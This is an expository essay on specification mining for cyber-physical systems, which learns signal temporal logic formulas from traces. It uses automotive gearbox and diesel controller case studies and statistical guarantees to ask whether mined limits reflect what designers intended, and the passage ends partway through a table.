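# Do temporal logic requirements mined from traces capture what the designer intended?

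## What a mined requirement is, and three things it might certify

Requirement mining, or specification mining, is a set of techniques for building a formal description of a system from records of what it did. An engineer gives a program recordings or simulations of, say, an engine controller, and the program returns a formula that all of them satisfy, such as "the pressure never overshoots its target by more than 100 units". For physical systems like cars and medical devices, the formula is usually in temporal logic, a family of languages for describing how things change over time. Engineers then treat the formula as a requirement and use it to check new versions of the design, document old code, or look for bugs. It is less clear that the formula deserves to be called a requirement, because a formula can fit everything a system did without describing what anybody wanted the system to do.

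### Why engineers mine requirements

In verification, somebody normally writes down what the system should do, and a tool then checks the system, or a simulation model of it, against that text. This only works if the text exists and a tool can read it. *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models* (Jin, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) lists some requirements found in the car industry: "better fuel-efficiency", "signal should eventually settle" and "resistance to turbulence". No program can check a simulation against these. The second, for example, doesn't specify how soon the signal must settle or how close counts as settled. The paper adds that systems that grew out of old models or old code normally have no written requirements at all.

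Without anything better, designers look at plots. In *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, the conference version of the same work, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) describe control engineers who compare traces by hand with informal requirements, or judge a design from simulation data and experience. Toyota engineers Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues similarly complain in a position paper, *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems*, that goals are often very high-level, like reducing exhaust emissions, and often haven't been translated into concrete targets. Even existing formal specifications can be incomplete or out of date, which Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues (2022) give as one reason for mining in *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications*. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) survey the same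 problem for a simpler logic about discrete events. They call writing specifications tedious and error-prone, and treat the shortage of them as a major bottleneck for formal methods.

Asarin, Donzé and colleagues (2012), in *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties*, address the "inverse problem" of finding a specification that a given set of traces satisfies. One use they had in mind was experimental biology. A biologist who fits a formula to measurements of a cell wants a short, readable description of the data. The question of what the designer intended doesn't arise there, as it does in engineering, because nobody designed the cell.

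### Signal temporal logic and robustness

A trace is a record of a system's signals over time, for example the speed, gear and engine temperature of a car during one drive. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for statements about traces. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced it for "specifying desired properties of continuous signals", so in its original use the formula came from a person who wanted something. The smallest statements compare a signal with a number, as in speed ≤ 120. Bigger ones join these with "and", "or" and "not", and with three operators that each carry a time window:

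- always[0,30] (speed ≤ 120) is true if the speed stays at or below 120 at every moment of the first 30 seconds.
- eventually[0,10] (speed > 60) is true if the speed goes above 60 at some moment in the first 10 seconds.
- (gear = 1) until[2,5] (speed > 20) is true if the speed is above 20 at some moment between 2 and 5 seconds, and the car stays in first gear up to that moment.

Formulas can be nested. In a later article, Maler and Ničković give a typical example, which requires that the size of a signal always stay below 6 and that, whenever a trigger switches on, the signal's size drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300 more.

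A trace either satisfies a formula or violates it, but it often helps to know by how much. Robustness is a number for this, positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. At exactly zero the trace sits on the limit, and for limits of the form "at most" that still counts as satisfying. The rules build the number up from the smallest statements:

- For speed ≤ 120 at one moment, robustness is 120 minus the speed.
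- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- For "A until B", look at each moment in the window, take the smaller of B's robustness there and A's lowest robustness up to then, and keep the best result.

Jin and colleagues use the example formula "always speed ≤ 120 and always engine speed ≤ 4,500 rpm". A run that peaks at 110 mph and 4,300 rpm scores 10 on the first half and 200 on the second, so its robustness is 10. If the speed had peaked at 125 mph instead, the robustness would be −5. The rule compares miles per hour with revolutions per minute as if they were the same unit. Jin and colleagues note this, and their tool, Breach, lets the user weight the parts. A robustness of 10 guarantees that any other trace that stays less than 10 away from the original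 at every moment also satisfies the formula.

### Templates, validity domains and tight limits

The engineer usually gives the miner a template, which is an STL formula with some of its numbers left open, and the miner fills them in. In always[0,τ] (speed ≤ π), the open numbers are a time τ and a threshold π. Setting τ to 30 and π to 120 gives the first formula in the list above. Some methods also search for the formula's structure. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) presents one that learns the structure and the numbers at the same time.

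Templates capture some of the designer's intent. Jin and colleagues drew most of theirs from conversations with designers, and the templates correspond to standard tests of design quality, such as how far a signal overshoots and how long it takes to settle. An overshoot template therefore reflects something designers cared about. But the number in the requirement comes from the traces, and it may not be the limit the designer intended.

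The validity domain of a template, for a given trace, is the set of parameter values that make the trace satisfy it. Suppose the template is always[0,τ] (x ≤ p), and the signal x climbs steadily from 0 to 4 over two seconds and never goes higher afterwards. If τ is 1, x reaches 2 by the end of the window, so any p ≥ 2 works. In general, the validity domain is the set of pairs (τ, p) with p ≥ 2τ for τ up to 2, and p ≥ 4 for larger τ.

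This template is monotonic in both parameters, meaning that moving a parameter in one direction can only make the formula easier to satisfy. Raising p makes it easier and raising τ makes it harder. A template like "x always lies between p and p + 10" is not monotonic, since raising or lowering p can put the signal outside the band. Monotonic templates are much faster to mine. If p = 5 works, so does every larger value, so a single test decides a whole region and the program can approximate the boundary by binary search. Asarin and colleagues first tried to compute validity domains exactly with algebra. On a three-parameter formula about recovery from a disturbance, this took 84 seconds for a signal with 16 sample points and ran past their ten-minute cutoff at 32. A search that exploited monotonicity handled all 1,024 points of the same signal.

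With several traces, the validity domain is the overlap of the individual domains, because the formula must hold on every trace. An extra trace can therefore shrink the domain but never enlarge it, so new data can only raise an upper limit. If one trace records a fault, the limit rises to include the fault, and later fault-free traces cannot lower it.

The program still has to choose one point from the domain, and most miners choose a tight one. Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, in *TeLEx*, a mining tool, define this for a set of traces T, a template φ with parameters p₁ to pₖ, and a small tolerance, here δ. The values v₁ to vₖ are δ-tight if

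1. every trace in T satisfies φ(v₁, …, vₖ), and
2. there are values v′₁ to v′ₖ, each within δ of the matching v, such that at least one trace in T violates φ(v′₁, …, v′ₖ).

The formula holds, but some small change to its parameters breaks it. With several parameters, this condition can be met even when some of them are far too loose. Suppose the template is "speed always at most π₁ and rpm always at most π₂", and the car peaked at 100 mph. Then π₁ = 100 and π₂ = 1,000,000 count as tight, because lowering π₁ alone breaks the formula. The definition in the 2013 paper by Jin and colleagues rules this out by requiring that the formula fail when any one parameter is tightened slightly and the others are held fixed. Even then, there can be many tight answers. In the example with the climbing signal, "at most 2 for the first second" and "at most 3 for the first second and a half" are both tight,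 and the user has to decide which parameter to tighten first.

Maximising robustness favours loose bounds, because robustness measures how well the traces satisfy the formula. If a car peaked at 100 mph, "always at most 100" has robustness 0 and "always at most 1,000" has robustness 900, so a program that maximises robustness will return 1,000 mph, or the largest number available. Jha and colleagues give an example where a car slows down during a turn and the template leaves open what speed it drops to. The tight limit of 8 has robustness 0, while a limit of 1,000 has robustness 992. Jin and colleagues write that knowing a car will never exceed 200 mph is not much use, and that it is more useful to know it can reach 100 but not 101.

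Asarin and colleagues say that, at least for templates that are not monotonic, one could argue that values deep inside the validity domain are safer than tight ones, because a slightly different run will still satisfy the formula. They describe tightness and robustness as conflicting goals and suggest showing the user the trade-offs. This seems correct, and it applies to monotonic templates too. People who set limits professionally usually leave a margin, and its size depends on the consequences of violating the limit. A trace contains no information about those consequences, and the tight formula leaves a margin of nearly zero because zero is the only choice that needs no further input.

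### Passive and active mining

Miners also differ in where their traces come from. In passive mining, the program works from a fixed set of traces. Sometimes this is the only option, as with self-driving systems already in vehicles, where Jha and colleagues mention that there is no easy way to design safe experiments. In active mining, the program can produce new traces by running the system or, more often, a simulation model of it. Typically it fits a tight formula to the traces, searches for an input that makes the model violate the formula (called falsification), adds the violating trace to the set, and fits again, until a search finds no violation.

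Active mining is clearly better at finding out what the system can do, but no better at finding out what it should do, because all the new traces come from the same system and the simulator doesn't mark which runs are dangerous and which are harmless.

### Three claims that one formula can make

Suppose a miner returns always[0,30] (speed ≤ 120). There are at least three ways to take this:

1. These traces satisfy it.
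2. Every behaviour of the system satisfies it.
3. The designers want it to hold.

Researchers easily slip from one of these claims to another. Jin and colleagues define a requirement as a mathematical expression of design goals or desirable properties, which is the third claim. Their algorithm is meant to find a formula that the system satisfies for every input, which is the second. Each round of fitting produces the strongest formula that the traces collected so far satisfy, which is the first. The meaning of "positive example" also varies. For Asarin and colleagues, positive examples are traces that occur, and negative examples, which nobody supplies, would be impossible traces. For Neider and Roy, positive means desirable and negative means undesirable. A run in which the brakes fail is therefore a positive example under Asarin and colleagues' definition and a negative one under Neider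 and Roy's.

**These traces satisfy the formula.** This is the one claim a mining tool can fully check, and the check is almost pure arithmetic. It depends on a few conventions, which usually matter little. A recording is a list of samples, so the tool has to fill in the gaps. Asarin and colleagues draw straight lines between samples, while Jha and colleagues hold each value until the next one arrives. Both methods miss a spike between two samples. "Always" with no end time also covers times after the recording stops, so Jin and colleagues extend the last value forever and assume that the simulation ran long enough for this to be reasonable.

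**Every behaviour of the system satisfies it.** This conclusion assumes that the traces already contain the system's worst case, at least for this template. Nothing in passive mining supports that assumption, so the support has to come from knowing how someone collected the data. Active mining instead assumes that the search would have found a violating run if one existed. That is more reasonable, but it is still an assumption. For the general class of systems that mix continuous physics with discrete switching, no algorithm can always determine whether a violating run exists.

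Jin and colleagues' pseudocode for their search returns "the system satisfies the formula" whenever the search finds no violation. They are more careful in the text, where they say that the tool may miss a counterexample. They argue that a formula is still useful, and "likely to be close to the actual requirement", if extensive simulation finds no violation. That may well be true, but they don't quantify "likely", and "actual requirement" could mean the system's true limit or the limit somebody wanted.

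Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, are stricter. One bad run proves that a parameter value fails, but no number of good runs can prove that it holds, so their method maps only the values that fail. If the traces come from a simulation, the conclusions also depend on the model behaving like the physical machine.

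**The designers want it to hold.** This claim is not a stronger version of the second one. Designers can want a formula that the system violates (that is what a bug is), and a system can satisfy plenty of formulas that nobody cares about. For a mined limit to match designer intent, meaning the set of behaviours that the people responsible would accept, two things have to be true:

- Runs that satisfy the formula are acceptable. For a simple upper limit, this needs the premise that everything in the traces was acceptable, including the most extreme run.
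- Runs that violate the formula are unacceptable. This needs the premise that the system already uses up its whole allowance, so that anything beyond what it has done so far would be too much.

The first premise often has some support. In slides for a talk on the method in *Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues sum up the situation with legacy code as "It's working, but I don't understand why!" If a controller has run for years without complaints, that is some evidence that its usual behaviour is fine, though a rare fault can also sit in the code for years. The second premise is much harder to defend, because an engineer can't learn from years of good service at 97 degrees whether 98 would have been a problem.

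The people who build these tools mostly know this. The same slides describe mined formulas as "as-is" properties of the design, with an instruction to ask the designer whether they are OK. In the position paper, Jin and colleagues call the output of mining a de facto specification, which an engineer should then refine into formal requirements. So in the intended workflow, a person supplies the missing premise. A person can also make the third claim true by decision. Hoxha and colleagues point out that when a system fails its specification, the design often stays as it is and the guarantees change to fit. This can be sensible, but the mined number then becomes the requirement because somebody adopted it, not because mining revealed what they had wanted all along.

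Engineers call this the distinction between verification and validation. Verification checks a system against a formula, and validation checks whether the formula, or the system, is what people need. (Jin and colleagues use "validation" for comparing behaviour with requirements, which is closer to verification in this sense.) A mined formula works well for verification. An engineer can mine version 1 of a controller and check version 2 against the result. A failure means that version 2 does something version 1 was never seen to do, and a pass means that version 2 stays within the limits of version 1's behaviour, faults included. Validation requires information from outside the traces.

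### An invented example: three temperature runs

In a made-up example, an engineer records three runs of a machine. The temperature peaks at 88 degrees in the first, 91 in the second and 97 in the third. The template is "the temperature is always at most p".

The validity domains are p ≥ 88, p ≥ 91 and p ≥ 97, and their overlap is p ≥ 97. With a tolerance of half a degree, 97 is tight, since all three runs satisfy it and the third run violates 96.5. The mined requirement is "always at most 97". On the three runs its robustness is 9, 6 and 0. (A limit of 1,000 would have scored 912, 909 and 903, which is why the miner does not go by robustness.)

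Now suppose that the designers had a limit in mind and never wrote it down. Perhaps it was 90, because a seal starts to soften above that. Or perhaps it was 120, because that is what the casing can take, and the machine just happens to run cool. Two new runs come in, one with a peak of 94 and one with a peak of 105:

| Peak of the new run | Mined formula (at most 97) | If the designers meant 90 | If the designers meant 120 |
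|---|---|---|---|
| 94 degrees | passes | faulty | harmless |
| 105 degrees | fails | faulty | harmless |

If the limit was 90, the formula accepts a faulty run at 94, and two of the three original runs were faulty too, and the miner built those faults into the requirement. If the limit was 120, the formula rejects a harmless run at 105, and someone may spend a week investigating a problem that does not exist.

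The traces are the same in both stories, so a program given only the traces and the template must return the same answer in both, and that answer must be wrong in at least one of them. (Here 97 is wrong in both.) Neither a better algorithm nor more data of the same kind would help. If a thousand further runs, or even a full mathematical proof, showed that the machine can reach 101 degrees and no more, the formula would become "always at most 101", and the designers could still have meant 90 or 120. The 90 story seems less likely, since a machine that breaks its own limit in two runs out of three would be a strange thing to build, but that judgment assumes that the machine mostly works as intended, and the engineer has to supply that assumption.

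Even a little outside information can make a difference, though. If someone who knows the machine said that the run at 91 was fine and the run at 97 was a fault, the limit would have to be at least 91 and below 97, and both of the stories above would be wrong.

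## An automatic gearbox model: how the mined limits depend on the search

Jin and colleagues tested their mining method on a simulated car with a four-speed automatic gearbox. The model includes an engine, a transmission and a vehicle, though they say it isn't a real industrial model. A thousand simulations take only minutes. The model's two inputs are the throttle position and the braking torque, and a lookup table sets the speeds at which the car changes gear. The traces record the car's speed, gear and engine speed in revolutions per minute (rpm).

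Jin and colleagues start with the limits from the earlier robustness example, 120 mph and 4,500 rpm, which represent the kind of requirement a person writes before looking at any traces. A single simulation breaks both limits. They point out that an engineer learns little from this result alone, and that it would be more useful to know what does hold. So they replace the two numbers with parameters and mine their values. The mined requirement is that the car stays below 155.5 mph and the engine below 4,857 rpm.

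If a designer really wanted limits of 120 mph and 4,500 rpm, the mined formula describes the fault. The car overshoots those limits by 35.5 mph and 357 rpm, and the mined limits are higher by exactly those amounts. Jin and colleagues didn't make a mistake, because they use the lower limits only as an illustration and present the higher ones as the model's operating range. But an engineer who received only the mined formula couldn't tell that anyone had wanted the lower limits.

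### The mining loop

The program found these numbers by active mining. In full, the loop runs as follows:

1. Simulate the car with an ordinary input and put the trace in a set.
2. Find tight parameter values for the traces in the set.
3. Search for an input that makes the car violate the resulting formula.
4. If the search finds one, add the new trace to the set and go back to step 2.
5. If the search finds none, return the formula.

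If the first drive peaks at 70 mph, the first candidate is "never above 70". The search then finds a drive that reaches 95, so the candidate becomes "never above 95", and so on. With the simplest choice of inputs, the real model needed 11 rounds and 120 simulations. The engineer can also start with several traces, and extreme ones sometimes save a few rounds.

The third step is the difficult one. A driver can move the throttle at any moment, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. The Breach tool therefore describes each input with a few numbers, such as the size and time of a sudden change in the throttle. It simulates some randomly chosen starting points, then runs Nelder–Mead from each one. This standard optimisation method repeatedly adjusts the numbers to lower the robustness and try to get it below zero.

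A search like this can miss a violation. The worst input may be one that those few numbers can't describe. Or it may lie too far from every starting point, so that Nelder–Mead stops at a harmless drive that no small change makes worse. For a few restricted classes of model, a complete search is possible, and finding no violation then proves the formula. Other tools prove formulas for broader classes, but Jin and colleagues found that these tools don't scale to the complex control systems they were interested in.

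They rely instead on their argument that a formula which survives extensive simulation is probably close to the "actual requirement". The gearbox results provide a test of this argument, at least if "actual requirement" means the car's true limit.

### Top speed: the search finds the true limit

The argument holds up well for speed and rpm. Holding the throttle wide open produces the highest value of both, so an engineer can find the right answer without any mining. Jin and colleagues mined the formula four times, describing the input with one number, then two (twice, with different search settings), then four. They got the correct values, 155.5 mph and 4,857 rpm, every time. The one-number inputs took 120 simulations and about 76 seconds of searching, while the four-number inputs took 2,362 simulations and about 14 minutes.

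This case is easy, though, because more throttle generally means more speed. Almost any step in the right direction lowers the robustness a little, so the search can follow the slope to the maximum. The search was also unnecessary here, since the answer was available without it.

### Second gear: the limit keeps moving

Another template reads "whenever the car shifts into second gear, it stays there for at least τ seconds". The tight value of τ is the shortest stay in any of the traces, give or take the tolerance. Jin and colleagues included this template because very short stays are a bad sign: rapid shifting makes the torque jump and gives a jerky ride. They ran the loop with three different numbers of random starting points:

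| Starting points | Simulations | Rounds of the loop | Mined minimum stay in second gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 5 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 7 | 0.1367 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 8 | 0.0586 s |

All three rows describe the same car. Each time, the loop ended normally, when the search could no longer find a run that violated the formula. An engineer who stopped after 77 simulations would have recorded that the gearbox holds second gear for at least a second, when it can leave about eighteen times sooner. This limit is overfitted, because it fits the traces the program happened to have but other runs of the same system violate it.

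The search does badly here because gears are whole numbers. The robustness of "gear = 2" is 0 in second gear and −1 in first. If the current candidate requires a stay of at least 1.05 seconds in second gear, stays of 3 seconds and 1.1 seconds both satisfy it with the same robustness, although the shorter stay is much closer to a violation. Nelder–Mead therefore has no slope to follow and gets stuck near its starting points. More starting points help because one of them is more likely to land on a very short stay.

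In the conference version, Jin and colleagues compared the search tool Breach with S-TaLiRo, an older falsification program. The mined minimum stay was 1.79 seconds with S-TaLiRo and 0.102 seconds with Breach. The S-TaLiRo run took more than five hours, nearly all of which went into computing robustness, and covered only 130 simulations. The Breach run covered 1,015 simulations in about seven minutes, but the researchers had first switched off the local optimisation, added a parameter for the time at which the car first accelerates, and ruled out braking and accelerating at once. They say a fair comparison would need the same preparation for S-TaLiRo. The mined number therefore depended on how well a person had set up the search, as well as on how long it ran.

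So the claim that an unbroken formula is probably close to the truth holds for one template and fails badly for another on the same small model. The word "extensive" is too vague to separate the two cases. A better sign is whether the limit stops changing as the search grows. The speed limit did not change while the number of simulations rose almost twentyfold, but the second-gear limit fell each time. Stability isn't proof, since a search that can't reach the worst case will also give a stable answer. Nobody knows whether 0.0586 seconds is the true minimum.

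A more thorough search also gives a weaker requirement here. A minimum stay of 1.05 seconds would have protected passengers from a jerky ride. The more accurate figure, 0.0586 seconds, is the shortest stay the search could provoke, so it permits almost any stay, even though the researchers had chosen the template to catch short ones.

This stay may not be a fault, though. It occurred while the car was shifting up from first to third, and a driver who accelerates hard may want to pass through second quickly. Jin and colleagues use "definitely undesirable" only for short trips from first to second and back, or from third to second and back. They report that a variant of the template ruled these out. (If they used the same kind of search, this means the search didn't find any.) The distinction between a quick upshift and a pointless double shift comes from knowing what a good gearbox does, and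 the original template doesn't include it.

### Tightening time first or engine speed first

The choice of which parameter to tighten first can also change the result a great deal. One template in the study says that the car cannot reach 100 mph within τ seconds while keeping its engine below π rpm. For this template, larger numbers make the claim stronger. Jin and colleagues mined it in both orders:

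- With time first, the car cannot reach 100 mph within 12.20 seconds while staying below 4,997 rpm.
- With engine speed first, the car cannot reach 100 mph within 49.90 seconds while staying below 3,682 rpm.

Neither formula implies the other. A new version of the car that reached 100 mph in 11 seconds at 4,800 rpm would break the first and satisfy the second, while one that took 30 seconds at 3,500 rpm would do the opposite. In the conference version, Jin and colleagues warn that different orders "can give drastically different results".

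Each formula has only one informative number. The engine never exceeds 4,857 rpm, so "below 4,997 rpm" is true of every drive, and the first formula means only that the car needs more than 12.20 seconds to reach 100 mph. The 4,997 is probably the top of the range the program was allowed to try. The 49.90 seconds in the second formula also looks like the top of its range, since it is almost exactly 50.

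Both formulas are also odd requirements. A car that accelerates faster than the old one would fail the first, and a car that reaches 100 mph at lower revs would fail the second, though most designers would be pleased with either change. Jin and colleagues call the template a measure of performance, and it works well as one, but an engineer who used it to check the next version would see an improvement reported as a failure.

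The 3,682 rpm in the 2015 article's results table also conflicts with the article's text, which gives 3,278 rpm. The number in the text seems to be left over from the 2013 experiment, because the 2013 table lists 3,278.3 rpm with S-TaLiRo and 3,273 rpm with Breach. The 2015 text and table also differ on the shortest stay in second gear, with 0.056 seconds in the text and 0.0586 in the table. The table is the better guide to the 2015 experiment because it lists the simulations and search settings behind each number.

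Because the 2013 limit was tight, some run must have reached 100 mph with the engine below roughly 3,283 rpm. If the model and the permitted inputs were the same in 2015, that run violates the 2015 formula, and the later search missed the true limit by about 400 rpm. If either changed, the two limits don't conflict.

The order in which the program tightens the limits isn't always arbitrary. The 2015 article also mines requirements for a fuel controller, which has to bring the mix of air and fuel back to its target after a disturbance. When the program tightened the error first, the mix stayed within 0.005 of the target from time 1.405 on. When it tightened the time first, the mix stayed within 0.0075 from time 1.244 on. Jin and colleagues consider both requirements worth having, because the first shows how accurate the controller is and the second shows how fast it is. Somebody who wants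 a single requirement has to decide which matters more, as a designer did for the diesel engine in the same article, and that decision brings a little of the designer's intent into the requirement through the program's settings.

### What random traces can guarantee

An engineer can also deal with limited traces statistically, by drawing runs at random instead of searching for the worst one. The engineer then calculates how often a new run is likely to break the mined limit.

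Suppose the engineer records N drives, independently and under the same conditions, and mines "speed always at most p". The mined limit is then the highest speed in any of the drives. Now take the speed that exactly 5% of all drives exceed, and call it q. The mined limit can only fall below q if all N drives stayed below q. Each drive does so with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95 to the power N. For 59 drives this is about 4.9%. So after 59 drives, the engineer can be 95% confident that at most 5% of future drives will break the mined limit. In general, if V is the true share of drives that break it, then for any share ε

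P(V > ε) ≤ (1 − ε)^N.

To get from 5% down to 1% at the same confidence, the engineer needs 299 drives.

With more parameters, there are more ways to fit the data by luck. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, prove a bound for d parameters:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i), summing over i from 0 to d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i traces out of N. The right-hand side is the chance that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N tries. With d = 1 it reduces to the simple formula above. With two parameters, reaching ε = 5% at 95% confidence takes 93 traces instead of 59. The parameter count matters because at most d of the traces determine the answer, meaning that removing any one of them would change it. Campi and Garatti give the example of the narrowest strip containing 1,650 random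 points in a plane. Three numbers describe the strip, and with about 99.999% confidence it captures at least 99% of the distribution the points came from.

This method is called the scenario approach. The user doesn't have to know the distribution, which is a big advantage, but the theorem has two conditions that matter for mining.

The first is convexity, which requires that the parameter values satisfying the template for each trace form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. "Speed at most π₁ and rpm at most π₂" meets this condition, because each trace satisfies it for all values above and to the right of a corner point. The template about reaching 100 mph fails it. A drive that reaches that speed after 20 seconds and peaks at 4,000 rpm satisfies the template if τ is below 20 or if π is at most 4,000, and these values form an L-shaped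 region. The bound for d = 2 therefore doesn't cover that template. If an engineer fixed the time in advance, say at 15 seconds, and mined only the engine speed, the one-parameter argument would work.

The second condition is that the traces are independent draws from one distribution. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points out that each sample must then come from a separate run, which is expensive and disruptive on real equipment. An hour of driving cut into 60 pieces doesn't give 60 independent samples. The paper also describes methods whose guarantees are certain rather than probabilistic. These methods cover the possible states and inputs with a grid and assume that the system can't change too abruptly between grid points. The number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

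In a later paper, *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach*, Garatti and Campi (2021) estimate the risk from the "complexity" of the solution, which is roughly the number of traces it depends on. Their confidence intervals are centred on the complexity divided by N, the total number of traces. A single speed limit depends on one trace, the fastest, so after 100 drives the estimated risk is around 1%.

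### Why counterexamples don't count as samples

These bounds don't apply to the mining loop, because most of its simulations aren't independent draws. The optimiser chooses each new input based on the previous results, and the loop adds a trace to the set because it broke the last formula. For example, the last second-gear run used 1,246 simulations, but we can't calculate its bound as 0.95 to the power 1,246, which is practically zero.

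An engineer can still combine the two methods. Adding traces never lowers a single upper limit, so the guarantee from 299 random drives still holds after the engineer adds any number of counterexamples, although the counterexamples don't count toward the 299.

A simpler option, which works for any template, is to freeze the formula once the loop has finished and test it on fresh random runs. If 1,000 new runs all satisfy it, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of such runs violate it. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters or on convexity, because the formula was fixed before the new runs began.

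A 0.3% violation rate is still weaker than the claim that every behaviour of the system satisfies the formula. The rate also depends on which drivers the engineer samples, because a simulation model doesn't come with a distribution of drivers. If the engineer draws from ordinary commutes, the fastest of 299 drives might reach 80 mph, and the guarantee would be valid for commutes but useless for a driver who floors the throttle. Falsification is much better at finding that driver. I expect most engineers would want both methods, since falsification looks for the worst case and sampling measures how common violations are.

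Neither bound shows what the designers want, because both measure only how often a run crosses the mined limit, regardless of whether anyone would object. Knowing for certain that no drive would ever exceed 155.5 mph would still settle only the second of the three claims, the one about every behaviour of the system.

### Conformal guarantees for learned formulas

Several recent papers attach guarantees to STL formulas with conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes only that the old and new traces are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption is slightly weaker than independence. If an engineer has 19 drives and is about to record a twentieth, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the fastest. The chance that the new drive exceeds the old maximum speed is therefore at most 1 in 20, so a single mined speed limit holds for the next drive with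 a probability of at least 95%.

This takes 19 drives instead of the earlier calculation's 59 because its guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 drives that the engineer might have recorded, including unlucky sets with no fast drives. The 59-drive calculation also limits the chance of recording such an unlucky set. Samari and colleagues note that some versions of conformal prediction come closer to this stronger guarantee.

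*pacSTL* (2025) helps with verification. The user supplies the formula, and the method calculates a range that contains its robustness with a stated probability. In *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead learn the formula from traces labeled "desired" or "not desired", looking for one that separates the two groups. Their method guarantees that the set of possible labels it returns for a new trace contains the correct one with a probability that the user chooses.

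Li and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm, with 2,000 trajectories for each task. In one task, the robot had to put block A into a basket and then block B, without violating a constraint. The learned formula requires block A to stay inside a certain rectangle from step 24 to step 38, but contains no condition on block B. It misclassifies about 2.2% of the test trajectories, compared with 5.4% for the same learning method without conformal training. Li and colleagues describe the formula as "simplified yet sufficient", which is true for classifying these trajectories.

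The formula leaves out half of the task. A robot that put block A in the basket and left block B on the table could satisfy it. Because the formula accepts every run in which block A ends up in the right place, its low error rate means that runs with A right and B wrong made up at most about 2.2% of the test data. The designers' intent was known, the labels reflected it, and the statistical guarantee was sound, but the formula still didn't capture that intent because the data contained too few examples of the mistake that would have made a condition on block B necessary.

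Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, extend the approach to many classes of behaviour, with one formula for each. They state that their guarantee covers the label, not whether a trace satisfies the formula. The program assigns a trace to the class whose formula fits it best, so the label can be correct even when the trace violates that formula. On recordings of a robot arm doing twelve tabletop tasks, the program classified about 90% of the test traces correctly, but only 71% satisfied the formula for their own class. For rotating an object, the learned height limit lay slightly outside the range of the recordings, and no test trace of that task satisfied the formula, though the program still classified 71% of them correctly.

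They also found that results can be good on average but poor for one class. On a synthetic dataset with seven classes, they aimed for sets that contained the correct label 90% of the time. When they calibrated on all classes together, six classes met the target and the seventh reached only 46%. Calibrating each class separately raised the seventh to 87%. Similarly, a mined gearbox limit that fails on 1% of all drives might fail on nearly every drive that includes one rare manoeuvre, such as braking hard during an upshift.

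## A diesel engine controller: a mined requirement that exposed a bug

The gearbox model had no intended users who could judge whether its mined limits were acceptable. In their industrial case, Jin and colleagues mined requirements for an experimental controller of a diesel engine's airpath, which supplies the engine with air, and they could ask the designers about the results. The model covers both the controller and the engine, and contains more than 4,000 blocks in Simulink, a block-diagram language common in the car industry.

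The model takes the fuel injection rate and the engine speed as inputs. Its output is the pressure in the intake manifold, the chamber that feeds air to the cylinders. In the formulas, the signal x is the difference between this pressure and its target. The published papers omit the actual pressures and times because they are proprietary, but they give the templates and describe how the search proceeded.

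### Overshoot and settling time

The designers said that overshoot mattered for this pressure, so Jin and colleagues started with the template always(c₁,T) (x < π). Here c₁ is the moment when the fuel injection rate jumps to a new level, T is the end of the simulation, and π is the limit on the overshoot. The search tool, S-TaLiRo, found simulations that exceeded each of the first seven candidate limits, but none that exceeded the eighth. The search took 7,000 simulations and 13 hours.

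The second template was always[τ,∞) (|x| < π), which means the error stays below π from time τ on. A control designer told the researchers that a short settling time mattered more than a small error, as long as the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude. So they had the program tighten τ first.

This time the loop stopped after four rounds. The fitted settling time had moved almost to the end of the trace, and the error was still above the tolerance. The search had found a run in which the pressure kept swinging around its target without settling, which engineers call hunting. Nobody had expected this, and the designers confirmed it was a real bug. Jin and colleagues traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table. Controllers save computing time by looking up approximate values in such tables instead of calculating them.

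The designers fixed the bug. They also removed some blocks to speed up the code, which left about 3,000, and Jin and colleagues mined the new model with the same two templates:

| Template | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 8 rounds, 7,000 simulations, 13 hours | 5 rounds, 4,733 simulations, 4.12 hours |
| Settling time | stopped after 4 rounds with the error above tolerance | 18 rounds, 100,828 simulations, 9.15 hours |

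In the repaired model, even the worst run the search found settled. But the search may have been smaller than the table suggests. The table lists 100,828 simulations in 9.15 hours, while the overshoot runs took about 3.1 seconds per simulation, a speed that allows roughly 10,500 simulations in that time. Unless the researchers ran many simulations in parallel, 100,828 looks like a misprint for 10,828.

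### Where the knowledge of intent came from

The program didn't recognise the bug. It reported a settling time near the end of the trace, and this was alarming only because of what the designers had already said. They had contributed four things:

- the idea that the pressure should settle at all, which is in the template
- the 10% tolerance
- the priority of settling time over error
- the verdict that the hunting was a fault and not, say, an acceptable response to an extreme input.

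The signal x also contains some intent, because it measures the distance from a target that somebody chose.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depended on the tolerance and the priority. Suppose a trace lasts 20 seconds and the tolerance is 10 units. With a healthy controller, the error peaks at 100, stays within 10 from 4 seconds on, and stays at 2 from 12 seconds on. With a faulty controller, the error also peaks at 100, but from 5 seconds on it swings between −30 and 30, and the trace ends on a peak. Here is what a miner would return for each trace under three settings:

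| Setting | Healthy controller | Faulty controller |
|---|---|---|
| Error capped at 10, find the shortest time | at most 10 from 4 s on | no time works |
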